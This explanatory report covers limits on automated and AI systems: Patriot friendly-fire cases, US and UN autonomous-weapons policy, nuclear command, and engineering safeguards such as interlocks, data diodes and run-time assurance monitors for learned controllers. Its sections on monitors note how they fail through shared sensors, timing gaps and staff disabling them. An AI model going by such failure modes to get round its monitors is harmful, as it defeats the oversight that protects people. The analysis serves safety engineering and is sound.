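During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot had entered service in the 1980s, long before the directive. Its crews could use a semi-automatic mode, in which they ordered each launch, or an automatic mode, in which the system fired unless they stopped it.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both men on board. The British inquiry found several causes:

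- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.
- The battery had poor communications and so lacked the wider picture of air traffic.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

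On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to published accounts, the army had by then told crews to keep their launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing. When the screens falsely showed a ballistic missile, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The commander had meant to prepare for a decision, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

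The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews were trained to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. The batteries engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a battery, a system that classified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly would still have mistaken about four for missiles. The board called for more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of information between units.

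The board's findings support an exemption for automatic fire when many missiles are coming and few friendly aircraft are nearby, but not for every defence against fast attacks. When there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft, waiting a little longer is less dangerous and prevents more mistakes. The Tornado case also shows the risk of relying on human approval. People made the decision to fire, but with one minute and a wrong label on the screen, they had little basis for overruling the computer. Research on over-reliance, discussed later, examines how often this happens.

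### Pressure to loosen the US rules

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI but also for reliable, controllable systems. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Washington Post reporting. The 2023 text applies until the department replaces it.

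*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the department revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April. The new text envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the 2023 directive does not require the department to continue.

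Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also sped up approvals for defences against drones in a memo signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. That is reasonable for a base under frequent attack, which can't use a defence until it is approved, but ten days leaves little time to discover a fault like Patriot's overly broad criteria. The memo does not change the rules on how troops may use the equipment.

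Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the decision to the war in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. Some of the projects were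 at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act that a Senate committee completed in June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement. It would also require weapons to have a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

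### Limits set by AI developers

Some developers restrict military use of their models through contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from its work for the department. In early 2026, the department demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he said current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the department to improve reliability. The department replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company should dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

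President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court decided who should set the limits on AI in weapons.

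OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. The contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the department can change its own policy. If the revised directive required less human control, the contract might allow more autonomy without renegotiation. Earlier, in February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

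The June memorandum strengthened the department's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary on the memorandum, observers largely see this rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

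Both sides have a reasonable case. An army cannot safely depend on software that its supplier might switch off during a battle, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a supplier often knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and suppliers in other safety-critical industries normally refuse to sell a product for a job it cannot do reliably. A contract could meet both concerns by excluding fully autonomous weapons from the start and giving the supplier no way to interfere with agreed uses. The exclusion would bind only that supplier, however, and the department could buy a different model.

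### Who decides on nuclear use

The statements about nuclear weapons are firmer, but most are policy, not binding law. In a 2022 joint paper, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment, and the UK's defence AI strategy promised human political control of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

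The US defence authorisation act for 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban.

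These commitments differ in how much of the process they cover. The Biden–Xi understanding and the Senate draft deal with the final decision. The 2022 joint paper also covers actions that inform it, which seem to include early warning, but it requires only human involvement there and does not rule out AI. A president who has to decide within minutes relies almost entirely on what the warning system reports. If the report is wrong, the president might order a launch because of it, even if machines are barred from ordering one.

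In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported five US missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Military planners also compare different kinds of sensor. If satellites and radars each misread a certain harmless event as an attack one time in 100, and their errors are independent, both will misread it only once in 10,000. But if a single AI model interprets the data from both, the same mistake could affect both readings, and the rate at which both are wrong could rise towards one in 100. This is called a common-cause failure, and it would look to the president like confirmation from two sources.

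Banning AI from early warning altogether might also be a mistake. A good model could spot false alarms that people miss, or detect a real attack sooner and so give the president more time to think. A rule could allow AI to analyse each sensor's data separately, but require at least one source of warning that does not use AI and require that officers see the original data as well as the model's conclusion.

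In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the US had made a similar commitment itself, which suggests that a government may accept a limit as national policy but object to other states writing it.

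### The talks on a treaty

Most of the international debate is about conventional weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

An expert group met in September 2026 to finish a draft text. Adevărul reports that the United States and Russia got several provisions removed during about 15 hours of talks on the last day. One would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely, and another would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack. The second would have been stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons to select and attack targets without such a check.

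The convention's review conference followed in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia, Israel and other big arms producers opposed them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to this opposition. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposed task changed during the week.

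| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
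| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold criticizes the outcome, while the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the two-year process a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But both acknowledge that governments have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding treaty, though any member can still refuse in 2028.

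#### The case for a treaty

Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to ban only certain kinds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a navy could probably keep its missile defences, which attack objects in a limited area under supervision. A drone that attacked any tank in a valley would face restrictions, and one that hunted soldiers would be illegal.

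The ICRC's most persuasive argument is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The laws of war require a commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. A commander who does not know what a weapon will attack cannot make either judgement. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement published during the conference, therefore called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Brazil's ambassador argued that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. In a UN committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

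#### The case against

The United States and Russia have long maintained that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that new binding rules are unnecessary. The US also argues that the technology can reduce harm, and the June memorandum states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. A weapon that recognises a school better than a frightened soldier does could reduce harm, but this would have to be shown for each weapon and each place it is used. The potential to reduce harm is also not a reason to drop the requirement that weapons work predictably.

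A second US concern is military disadvantage. If an enemy's weapons react in one second and a US operator takes ten, the US may lose by keeping people in the loop. This is a real problem in missile defence, where the ICRC's proposal would allow automatic fire. It is less obviously a problem for attacks on bridges, depots or parked vehicles, because these targets will usually still be there a few minutes later.

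Verification would also be difficult. A software update could allow a drone that had required an operator's approval to attack without it, and an inspector examining the aircraft would see no difference. States could require weapons to record each human decision, as the Senate draft does for target selection, but a government that wanted to cheat could withhold or alter the records.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, where no single state would have a veto. States banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, in a treaty that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and use of the mines fell sharply. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers might also lose members,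 particularly those that border one of these powers.

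## How can a limit be built into the equipment?

Engineers can build a limit into equipment in two main ways. They can leave the controller without the physical means to exceed the limit, or they can add a simple device that takes over before harm occurs. Either method is stronger than relying on the controller to follow a rule. A poor controller still raises the risk of an accident, even when it cannot interfere with the protection system.

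### Why an instruction is weaker

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that must stay below 100 bar, and the owner wants learned software to control the flow of gas into it. The owner could fit an inlet pipe too narrow to carry a dangerous flow. The pipe would still limit the gas if a fault, a bad update or an intruder disabled the software's own rules. A 90 bar limit written in the operating manual or the software's settings would work only if the software read the pressure correctly, applied the limit in every situation and was still the version the engineers had tested.

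The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its maker had relied on software instead of the hardware interlocks used in an earlier model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20's software turned out to have one of the same faults, but its hardware blocked the overdose, so the fault did little more than blow fuses.

Valves and relays fail too, but engineers have data on how often.

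### Separate protection and limited actuators

A separate protection system for the vessel would have its own pressure sensor, logic and relief valve. The learned controller would have no connection that let it change the pressure at which the valve opens. Engineers sometimes weaken this separation by accident, for example by programming both systems from one workstation. Anything that gains control of the workstation can then change both systems.

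Engineers can also limit the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. A mechanical stop might prevent the inlet valve from opening more than 40 per cent, whatever the controller commands. A slow motor limits how fast the valve can move. If the valve takes 60 seconds to open fully, a 10-second fault can move it by only a sixth of its range. The designer should limit movement only in the dangerous direction, since a valve that opens slowly may still need to close fast.

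These limits apply all the time, even when the plant could safely exceed them. For example, a fixed stop prevents the owner from filling the vessel quickly while the pressure is low.

### Interlocks and one-way links

A hardware interlock blocks an action only under certain conditions. In the factory described earlier, power for the welding robot's motors could pass through a switch on the safety gate. When someone opens the gate, the controller can still send commands, but the motors have no power. A broken wire has the same effect, so the most likely fault leaves the robot stopped. The vessel could have a similar circuit that cuts power to one inlet valve while the other is open. The main weakness of interlocks is that people bypass them, often to keep production going during a fault, and sometimes permanently.

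A one-way link lets software read plant data but not send anything back. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network, using one-way transfer where the data must reach business networks. The strictest form is a data diode, which typically has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the other. A firewall also blocks traffic, but it relies on settings that someone could change.

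The receiving computer cannot report that a message was lost, so the sender has to repeat everything. If one message in 1,000 goes missing, sending three copies reduces the loss rate to one in a billion, if the losses are independent. The link suits software that only gives advice, but it cannot be used for a controller that has to act on the plant. It also does not stop people from carrying out bad advice or bringing in a program on a memory stick.

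### Run-time assurance

Many actions are safe only under some conditions. Opening the inlet valve is harmless at 50 bar but could be disastrous at 95. A fixed stop limits the valve the same way at both pressures, and interlocks for every combination of conditions would soon become complicated. Run-time assurance uses a simple monitor that checks the system as it operates and switches from the complex controller to a simple one when necessary.

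Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this idea in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's Simplex architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove this for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is therefore always sorted correctly, even if the fast program is badly flawed.

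A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. In Sha's solution, the monitor rejects a command if the simple controller might be unable to keep the system stable afterward. It allows any other command, even a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

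For this to work, Sha requires engineers to verify three things:

- Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between them.
- The simple controller always runs in time.
- The simple controller works correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to controllers built partly from large general-purpose models. It points out that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so it does not need to match the abilities of the model-based controller.

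ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into design requirements. ASTM is a standards body, and the practice is voluntary. It is mainly for drones, though ASTM says parts may suit crewed aircraft. ASTM still lists it as active. The table applies the practice's four components to the vessel.

| Component | Task | In the vessel |
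|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks that the data are plausible | Compares readings from two pressure sensors |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether to intervene | Compares the pressure with a set threshold |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source only | Disconnects the learned controller |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Closes the inlet and opens the relief valve |

The designer must develop these four components to the level of rigour that the safety assessment requires. The learned controller does not have to meet that level, and the owner may be able to update it without repeating the whole approval. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

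Designers also have to decide what happens after the monitor intervenes. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the simple controller stays in charge permanently in the traditional Simplex design. ASTM allows the complex controller to resume control once its behaviour is acceptable, but tells designers to prevent frequent switching. The vessel's monitor might therefore wait until the pressure had fallen to 80 bar before handing back control.

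### When must the monitor act?

The monitor has to intervene well before the pressure reaches 100 bar, because detection and relief take time. Suppose the pressure can rise by 2 bar per second, the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to detect a problem, and the relief system takes another 3 seconds to stop the rise. The latest safe threshold is

100 − 2 × (1.5 + 3) = 91 bar

In ASTM's terms, 100 bar is the predefined bound and 91 bar is the trigger threshold. If the pressure passes 91, the recovery function has to keep it from reaching 100, or the whole arrangement has failed. A threshold of 91 leaves no margin for sensor error or a slow valve, so a designer would choose a slightly lower one.

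The calculation depends on the assumed rise rate. The table shows what happens if that rate is wrong.

| Actual rise rate (bar per second) | Peak pressure if the monitor acts at 91 bar | Latest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.75 bar | 93.25 bar |
| 2 | 100 bar | 91 bar |
| 2.5 | 102.25 bar | 88.75 bar |
| 3 | 104.5 bar | 86.5 bar |

If the pressure rises at 3 bar per second, the vessel exceeds its limit even though the sensor, the monitor and the relief valve all work as designed. The old controller might never have opened both inlet valves together, so the engineers measured a maximum of 2 bar per second and treated it as a property of the vessel. A new, learned controller might learn to open both valves to fill the vessel faster, which could raise the rate to 3 bar per second.

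The safe threshold depends on the fastest rise that could happen next, so a monitor can't set it safely from the current rate alone. At 0.5 bar per second, such a monitor would wait until 97.75 bar. If the controller opened both valves at 97 bar and the rate jumped to 3 bar per second, the pressure would peak at 110.5 bar. A narrow inlet pipe, or an interlock that prevents both valves from opening at once, physically limits the rise to 2 bar per second, which makes the 91 bar threshold sound for any controller.

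ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They also need to keep checking these figures once the equipment is in service. If wear increased the relief time from 3 seconds to 5, the pressure could reach 104 bar even if the software stayed the same.

### A learned controller in orbit

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first successful test in orbit of an AI controller that points a satellite. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and was launched in January 2025. It turns by changing the speed of three small wheels inside it. A neural network trained entirely in simulation controlled the wheels, within limits the team calls a Safety Cage.

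The cage limited two wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third to 700, and also limited how fast their speeds could change. A separate software module ran alongside the controller and would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second around any axis. Spinning too fast could strain the antennas and interrupt communications. Each experiment could last no more than 15 minutes.

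The limits on wheel speed would not have been enough by themselves. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, the satellite's spin is

wheel speed × (wheel's inertia ÷ satellite's inertia)

Based on the figures from Djebko and colleagues, a wheel at its limit would turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either short axis, but about 24 around its long axis. The satellite therefore needed the module that monitored the spin itself.

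The network first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025. The team then retrained it in a simulation that included the cage's limits. On 17 December the new version completed seven manoeuvres in a row, each time bringing the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 44 to 96 seconds. It succeeded even though the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, a fault the simulation had not included.

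These results are good evidence that the network can transfer from simulation to a real satellite, but weak evidence that it is reliable. Seven successes rule out only failure rates above about 35 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results are even weaker evidence that the cage works, because it did not have to shut the controller down during those manoeuvres. Engineers have to test a monitor like this by deliberately creating conditions that should trigger a shutdown.

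Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on a modified F-16 fighter, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. Instead of switching abruptly, it gradually blended the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe manoeuvre

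Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. This gradual change makes intervention less disruptive, but it needs an accurate model of the aircraft, much as the vessel's monitor needs the right rise rate.

In these flights the system supervised a human, though the method could also apply to a learned controller. The same aircraft has flown under machine-learning control. The Air Current reports that during those flights an older system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently, but Edwards Air Force Base says they did not need to.

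### A poor controller still adds risk

Suppose the vessel's protection system is completely separate from the learned controller and fails on one demand in 10,000. With one demand a year, the expected number of accidents is

1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ a year

or one in 10,000 years. If a poor controller lets the pressure rise too far ten times a year, it becomes

10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ a year

or one in 1,000 years. As in the nuclear regulators' turbine example, the protection system is as reliable as before, but accidents are more likely. The effect can also be beneficial, since a controller that caused only one demand in ten years would make accidents ten times rarer.

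Barring the controller from the protection system is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The owner should also limit how many demands the controller may cause, for example by withdrawing it after the third demand within a year. If demands arrive at random, a controller that averages one a year would reach three in about 8 per cent of years. One that averages ten a year would almost certainly reach three, after about three and a half months on average. The rule would remove most poor controllers long before an accident became likely, but it would occasionally remove a good one.

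The owner may also have to reassess the protection system, because at ten demands a year the per-hour limits in IEC 61508 apply instead of the per-demand ones.

### Where run-time assurance fails

The method needs a safe state, and some systems have a better one than others. InnoCube has solar panels on each of its long sides, so it can tumble with its controller off and still collect enough power. An aircraft cannot switch off in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision system that rolls the wings level and pulls up, which works only if there is still room to climb. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators note that for some uses of AI, conventional technology may be unable to intervene effectively.

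ASTM accounts for this by counting only the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor covers 95 per cent of the expected conditions and the recovery function covers 90 per cent, the overlap may be as little as 85 per cent. The designer must keep the system within that overlap.

A monitor can fail if it shares sensors with the system it checks, even when its software is independent. InnoCube's cage and its neural network both received the satellite's gyroscope readings. If the gyroscope read too low, the network might spin the satellite too fast without the cage detecting it. A second sensor of a different type would help, but it adds cost and weight, and the designer has to decide which reading to use when the two differ.

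A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. In one InnoCube test, the measured speed of the third wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm), although the satellite's motion showed that the wheel's actual speed had not changed. If the wheel had been turning faster than 515 rpm, the reading would have exceeded the limit of 700 rpm, and a monitor relying on it would have shut down a controller that was working properly.

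Reducing needless trips usually makes the monitor slower. Suppose the vessel's monitor checks the pressure every second, and one reading in 10 million is falsely high. That would cause about three needless trips a year. Requiring two high readings in a row would almost eliminate them, if the errors are independent, but it would add a second to the detection time, so the threshold would have to fall from 91 bar to 89. If the vessel normally runs at up to 88 bar, ordinary fluctuations may then trip the monitor, and staff tired of this may switch it off.

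The monitor also enforces only the limits its designers chose. In driving experiments, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that monitoring the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to keep its mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty. Similarly, the vessel's monitor would keep the pressure below 100 bar but would not stop the controller from filling the vessel with the wrong gas.

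## Why are the limits hard to enforce on older installations?

Safety authorities apply most of their limits when someone designs a new plant, vehicle or device. An older installation, meaning one approved under earlier rules and still in service, usually keeps its original approval. Its owner can change it piece by piece, and each change may be too small to trigger the current rules. The owner may not know exactly what equipment is installed. Most of this equipment runs conventional software or none at all, but learned software could be introduced in the same ways.

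### Old approvals stay valid

Few companies would build a power station if every new standard could make it illegal. US nuclear rules therefore base the requirements for a reactor's protection system partly on the plant's age. If the construction permit was issued before 1971, the system only has to match the plant's licensing documents. If the permit was issued between 1971 and May 1999, the owner may follow an older standard, IEEE 279, instead of IEEE 603-1991, which newer plants must meet.

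The NRC can impose new requirements on an existing plant, a process it calls backfitting. Unless a requirement is needed to make the plant adequately safe or bring it into compliance with existing rules, the agency must show that the requirement would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to change how it sets new requirements for existing facilities.

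US chemical plants have more freedom. Under a binding rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a company may keep equipment built to codes no longer in general use if the company itself determines and documents that the equipment is safe. A plant from the 1970s may have few records on which to base that judgement.

### When a US nuclear plant may change its equipment

The binding rule on changes at US nuclear plants is section 50.59, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It lets an owner change the plant without the NRC's prior approval unless the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, or would do any of the following:

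- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an analysed accident happens, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction, or in the consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the plant's safety case relies on

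Under this rule, an owner could normally replace a worn pump controller with an identical one. But if the owner replaces four analogue trip channels with four computers running the same program, a fault in that program might disable all four channels at once. If the original analysis did not cover that result, the owner needs a licence amendment. The same would be true of four copies of a neural network.

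The owner decides whether a change meets any of these criteria. The owner must write an evaluation and keep it for as long as the plant has a licence, but only has to send the NRC a brief summary, at least once every 24 months. NRC inspectors check samples of the evaluations, usually after the owner has made the changes. In 1999 the NRC rewrote the criteria because of concerns about changes at some plants, after finding that its staff and the industry had interpreted the rule differently.

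Small changes can also accumulate. Under section 50.59, the owner compares each new change with the plant as earlier changes have left it, not with the plant that the NRC first licensed. Industry guidance that the NRC accepts treats an increase of less than 10 per cent in an accident's frequency as minimal, provided that the accident remains rare. If an owner made ten changes that each raised the frequency by 9 per cent, the total effect would be

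1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

The accident would be more than twice as likely, although each change was minimal. In practice many changes reduce risk. The owner must also keep the plant's safety analysis up to date, so a reviewer could notice the trend. But the rule does not require anyone to review the ten changes together.

### Software inside replacement parts

An owner may also install software by accident. When a relay or pump controller wears out, the original model may no longer be on sale, and its replacement may contain a small computer. The NRC's *Embedded Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems* (2016), a notice to licence holders, says that safety equipment may contain such devices even if the purchasing documents do not mention them. Its examples include valve actuators, circuit breakers, time-delay relays and emergency diesel generators. The notice clarifies how existing rules apply but requires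 no specific action.

A fault in such software can stay hidden until a particular condition triggers it. Identical digital relays may all meet that condition at once, whereas old mechanical relays tend to wear out at different times. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the owner replaced mechanical timers with microprocessor-based ones in the equipment that connects pumps and other loads to the emergency generators, and the new timers suffered a common-cause failure. According to the NRC, the checks before installation had not adequately represented the timers' operating conditions.

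The NRC requires an assessment of common-cause failure even for simple devices. In *Panel on Challenges of Licensing COTS Digital Components*, Arndt (2019) explained that US reviews of simple and complex digital systems differed very little. A pressure sensor with a small chip may therefore need much of the same work as a far more complicated device. Some respondents to the NRC's draft notice asked how much testing would be enough and pointed out that industry worldwide had used similar devices successfully. A record of successful use is useful evidence if it covers the same software version in similar conditions, and the Beaver Valley timers show why the conditions matter.

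In the UK, the industry calls such devices "smart" instruments, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two kinds of evidence about their software. The first is evidence that the manufacturer developed it well, which UK nuclear companies check with a shared questionnaire called EMPHASIS, based on IEC 61508. The second is independent testing and analysis, which is more extensive for more important functions. Both depend on the manufacturer's cooperation, and a company that sells thousands of sensors to oil refineries has little reason to open its development records for an order of twenty. The assessment also applies to a particular version of the software, so an update can make part of the assessment out of date.

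These methods would be less effective for learned software, because its requirements and code reveal little about what it has learned.

### Shared cables and networks

Older plants may also lack the separation between control and protection that regulators now expect. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the sealing material around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor, because cables for supposedly independent equipment ran close together. The operators cooled the reactor by other means. The NRC later required existing plants to protect the cables they need for a safe shutdown, but it granted hundreds of exemptions, partly because owners could not easily move walls and cable routes.

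Computer networks have created new connections of this kind. On 19 August 2006, both pumps that circulate water through the reactor at Browns Ferry Unit 3 stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC reports that too much traffic on the plant's network made the pump controllers malfunction. The traffic probably came from a faulty controller in a water-purification system. The plant had no such network when the unit started up in 1977, so a fault in the water-purification system could not have stopped the pumps this way. Later upgrades connected the two systems.

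None of this equipment belonged to the protection system, and the operators shut down safely. But limiting what the purification controller was allowed to do would not have prevented the failure, because nobody had given it control of the pumps. An engineer could have found the connection in advance only by having an accurate, current network diagram and asking what would happen if one device sent too much data.

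### What owners know about their equipment

Many industrial companies lack such a diagram. Dragos, which sells security services for industrial networks, reported that about 80 per cent of the customers it assessed in 2022 could see little or nothing of what was happening on their control networks, and that about half had poor separation between networks. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, only about 13 per cent of organisations said they could see every stage of an attack on their control systems.

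Much of the equipment is also out of date. Microsoft reported in 2023 that 78 per cent of the industrial devices it monitored on customers' networks had known security weaknesses. About 46 per cent of the devices ran built-in software for which patches were no longer available.

These figures probably do not represent industry as a whole, because Dragos and Microsoft sell monitoring and their customers are not a random sample. Some customers may buy an assessment because they already suspect a problem, and companies that never look may be in a worse state. The figures also measure security, not AI use, so they do not show how many older plants already contain learned software. But a company that cannot list its devices cannot reliably tell whether any of them contain it.

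CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Older equipment often lacks the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs, which limits how much AI an owner can add to it directly. The owner may instead connect the equipment to a newer device that reads its data, giving an old controller a network connection it never had.

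### One protection upgrade

Replacing the old equipment properly is often the safest course, but it is slow and expensive. The three reactors at Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina entered service in 1973 and 1974 with analogue protection systems. Duke applied in 2005 to replace them with digital ones, then had to submit a new application in January 2008. The NRC approved it two years later. Duke installed the new system on the first reactor in 2011 and on the others in 2012 and 2013, at a reported total cost of about $250 million.

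The work took eight years from the first application to the last reactor, even though the software was conventional and came from an established supplier. Part of the difficulty was common-cause failure, which the design had to address with backup equipment of a different kind.

Owners also try to fit such work into a planned shutdown for refuelling, usually every 18 to 24 months. If a reactor produces 850 megawatts and the electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, each extra day of shutdown costs

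850 × 24 × $40 ≈ $816,000

in lost sales. An owner who can keep the old system running with spare parts may reasonably put off the replacement for another two years, and then do so again.

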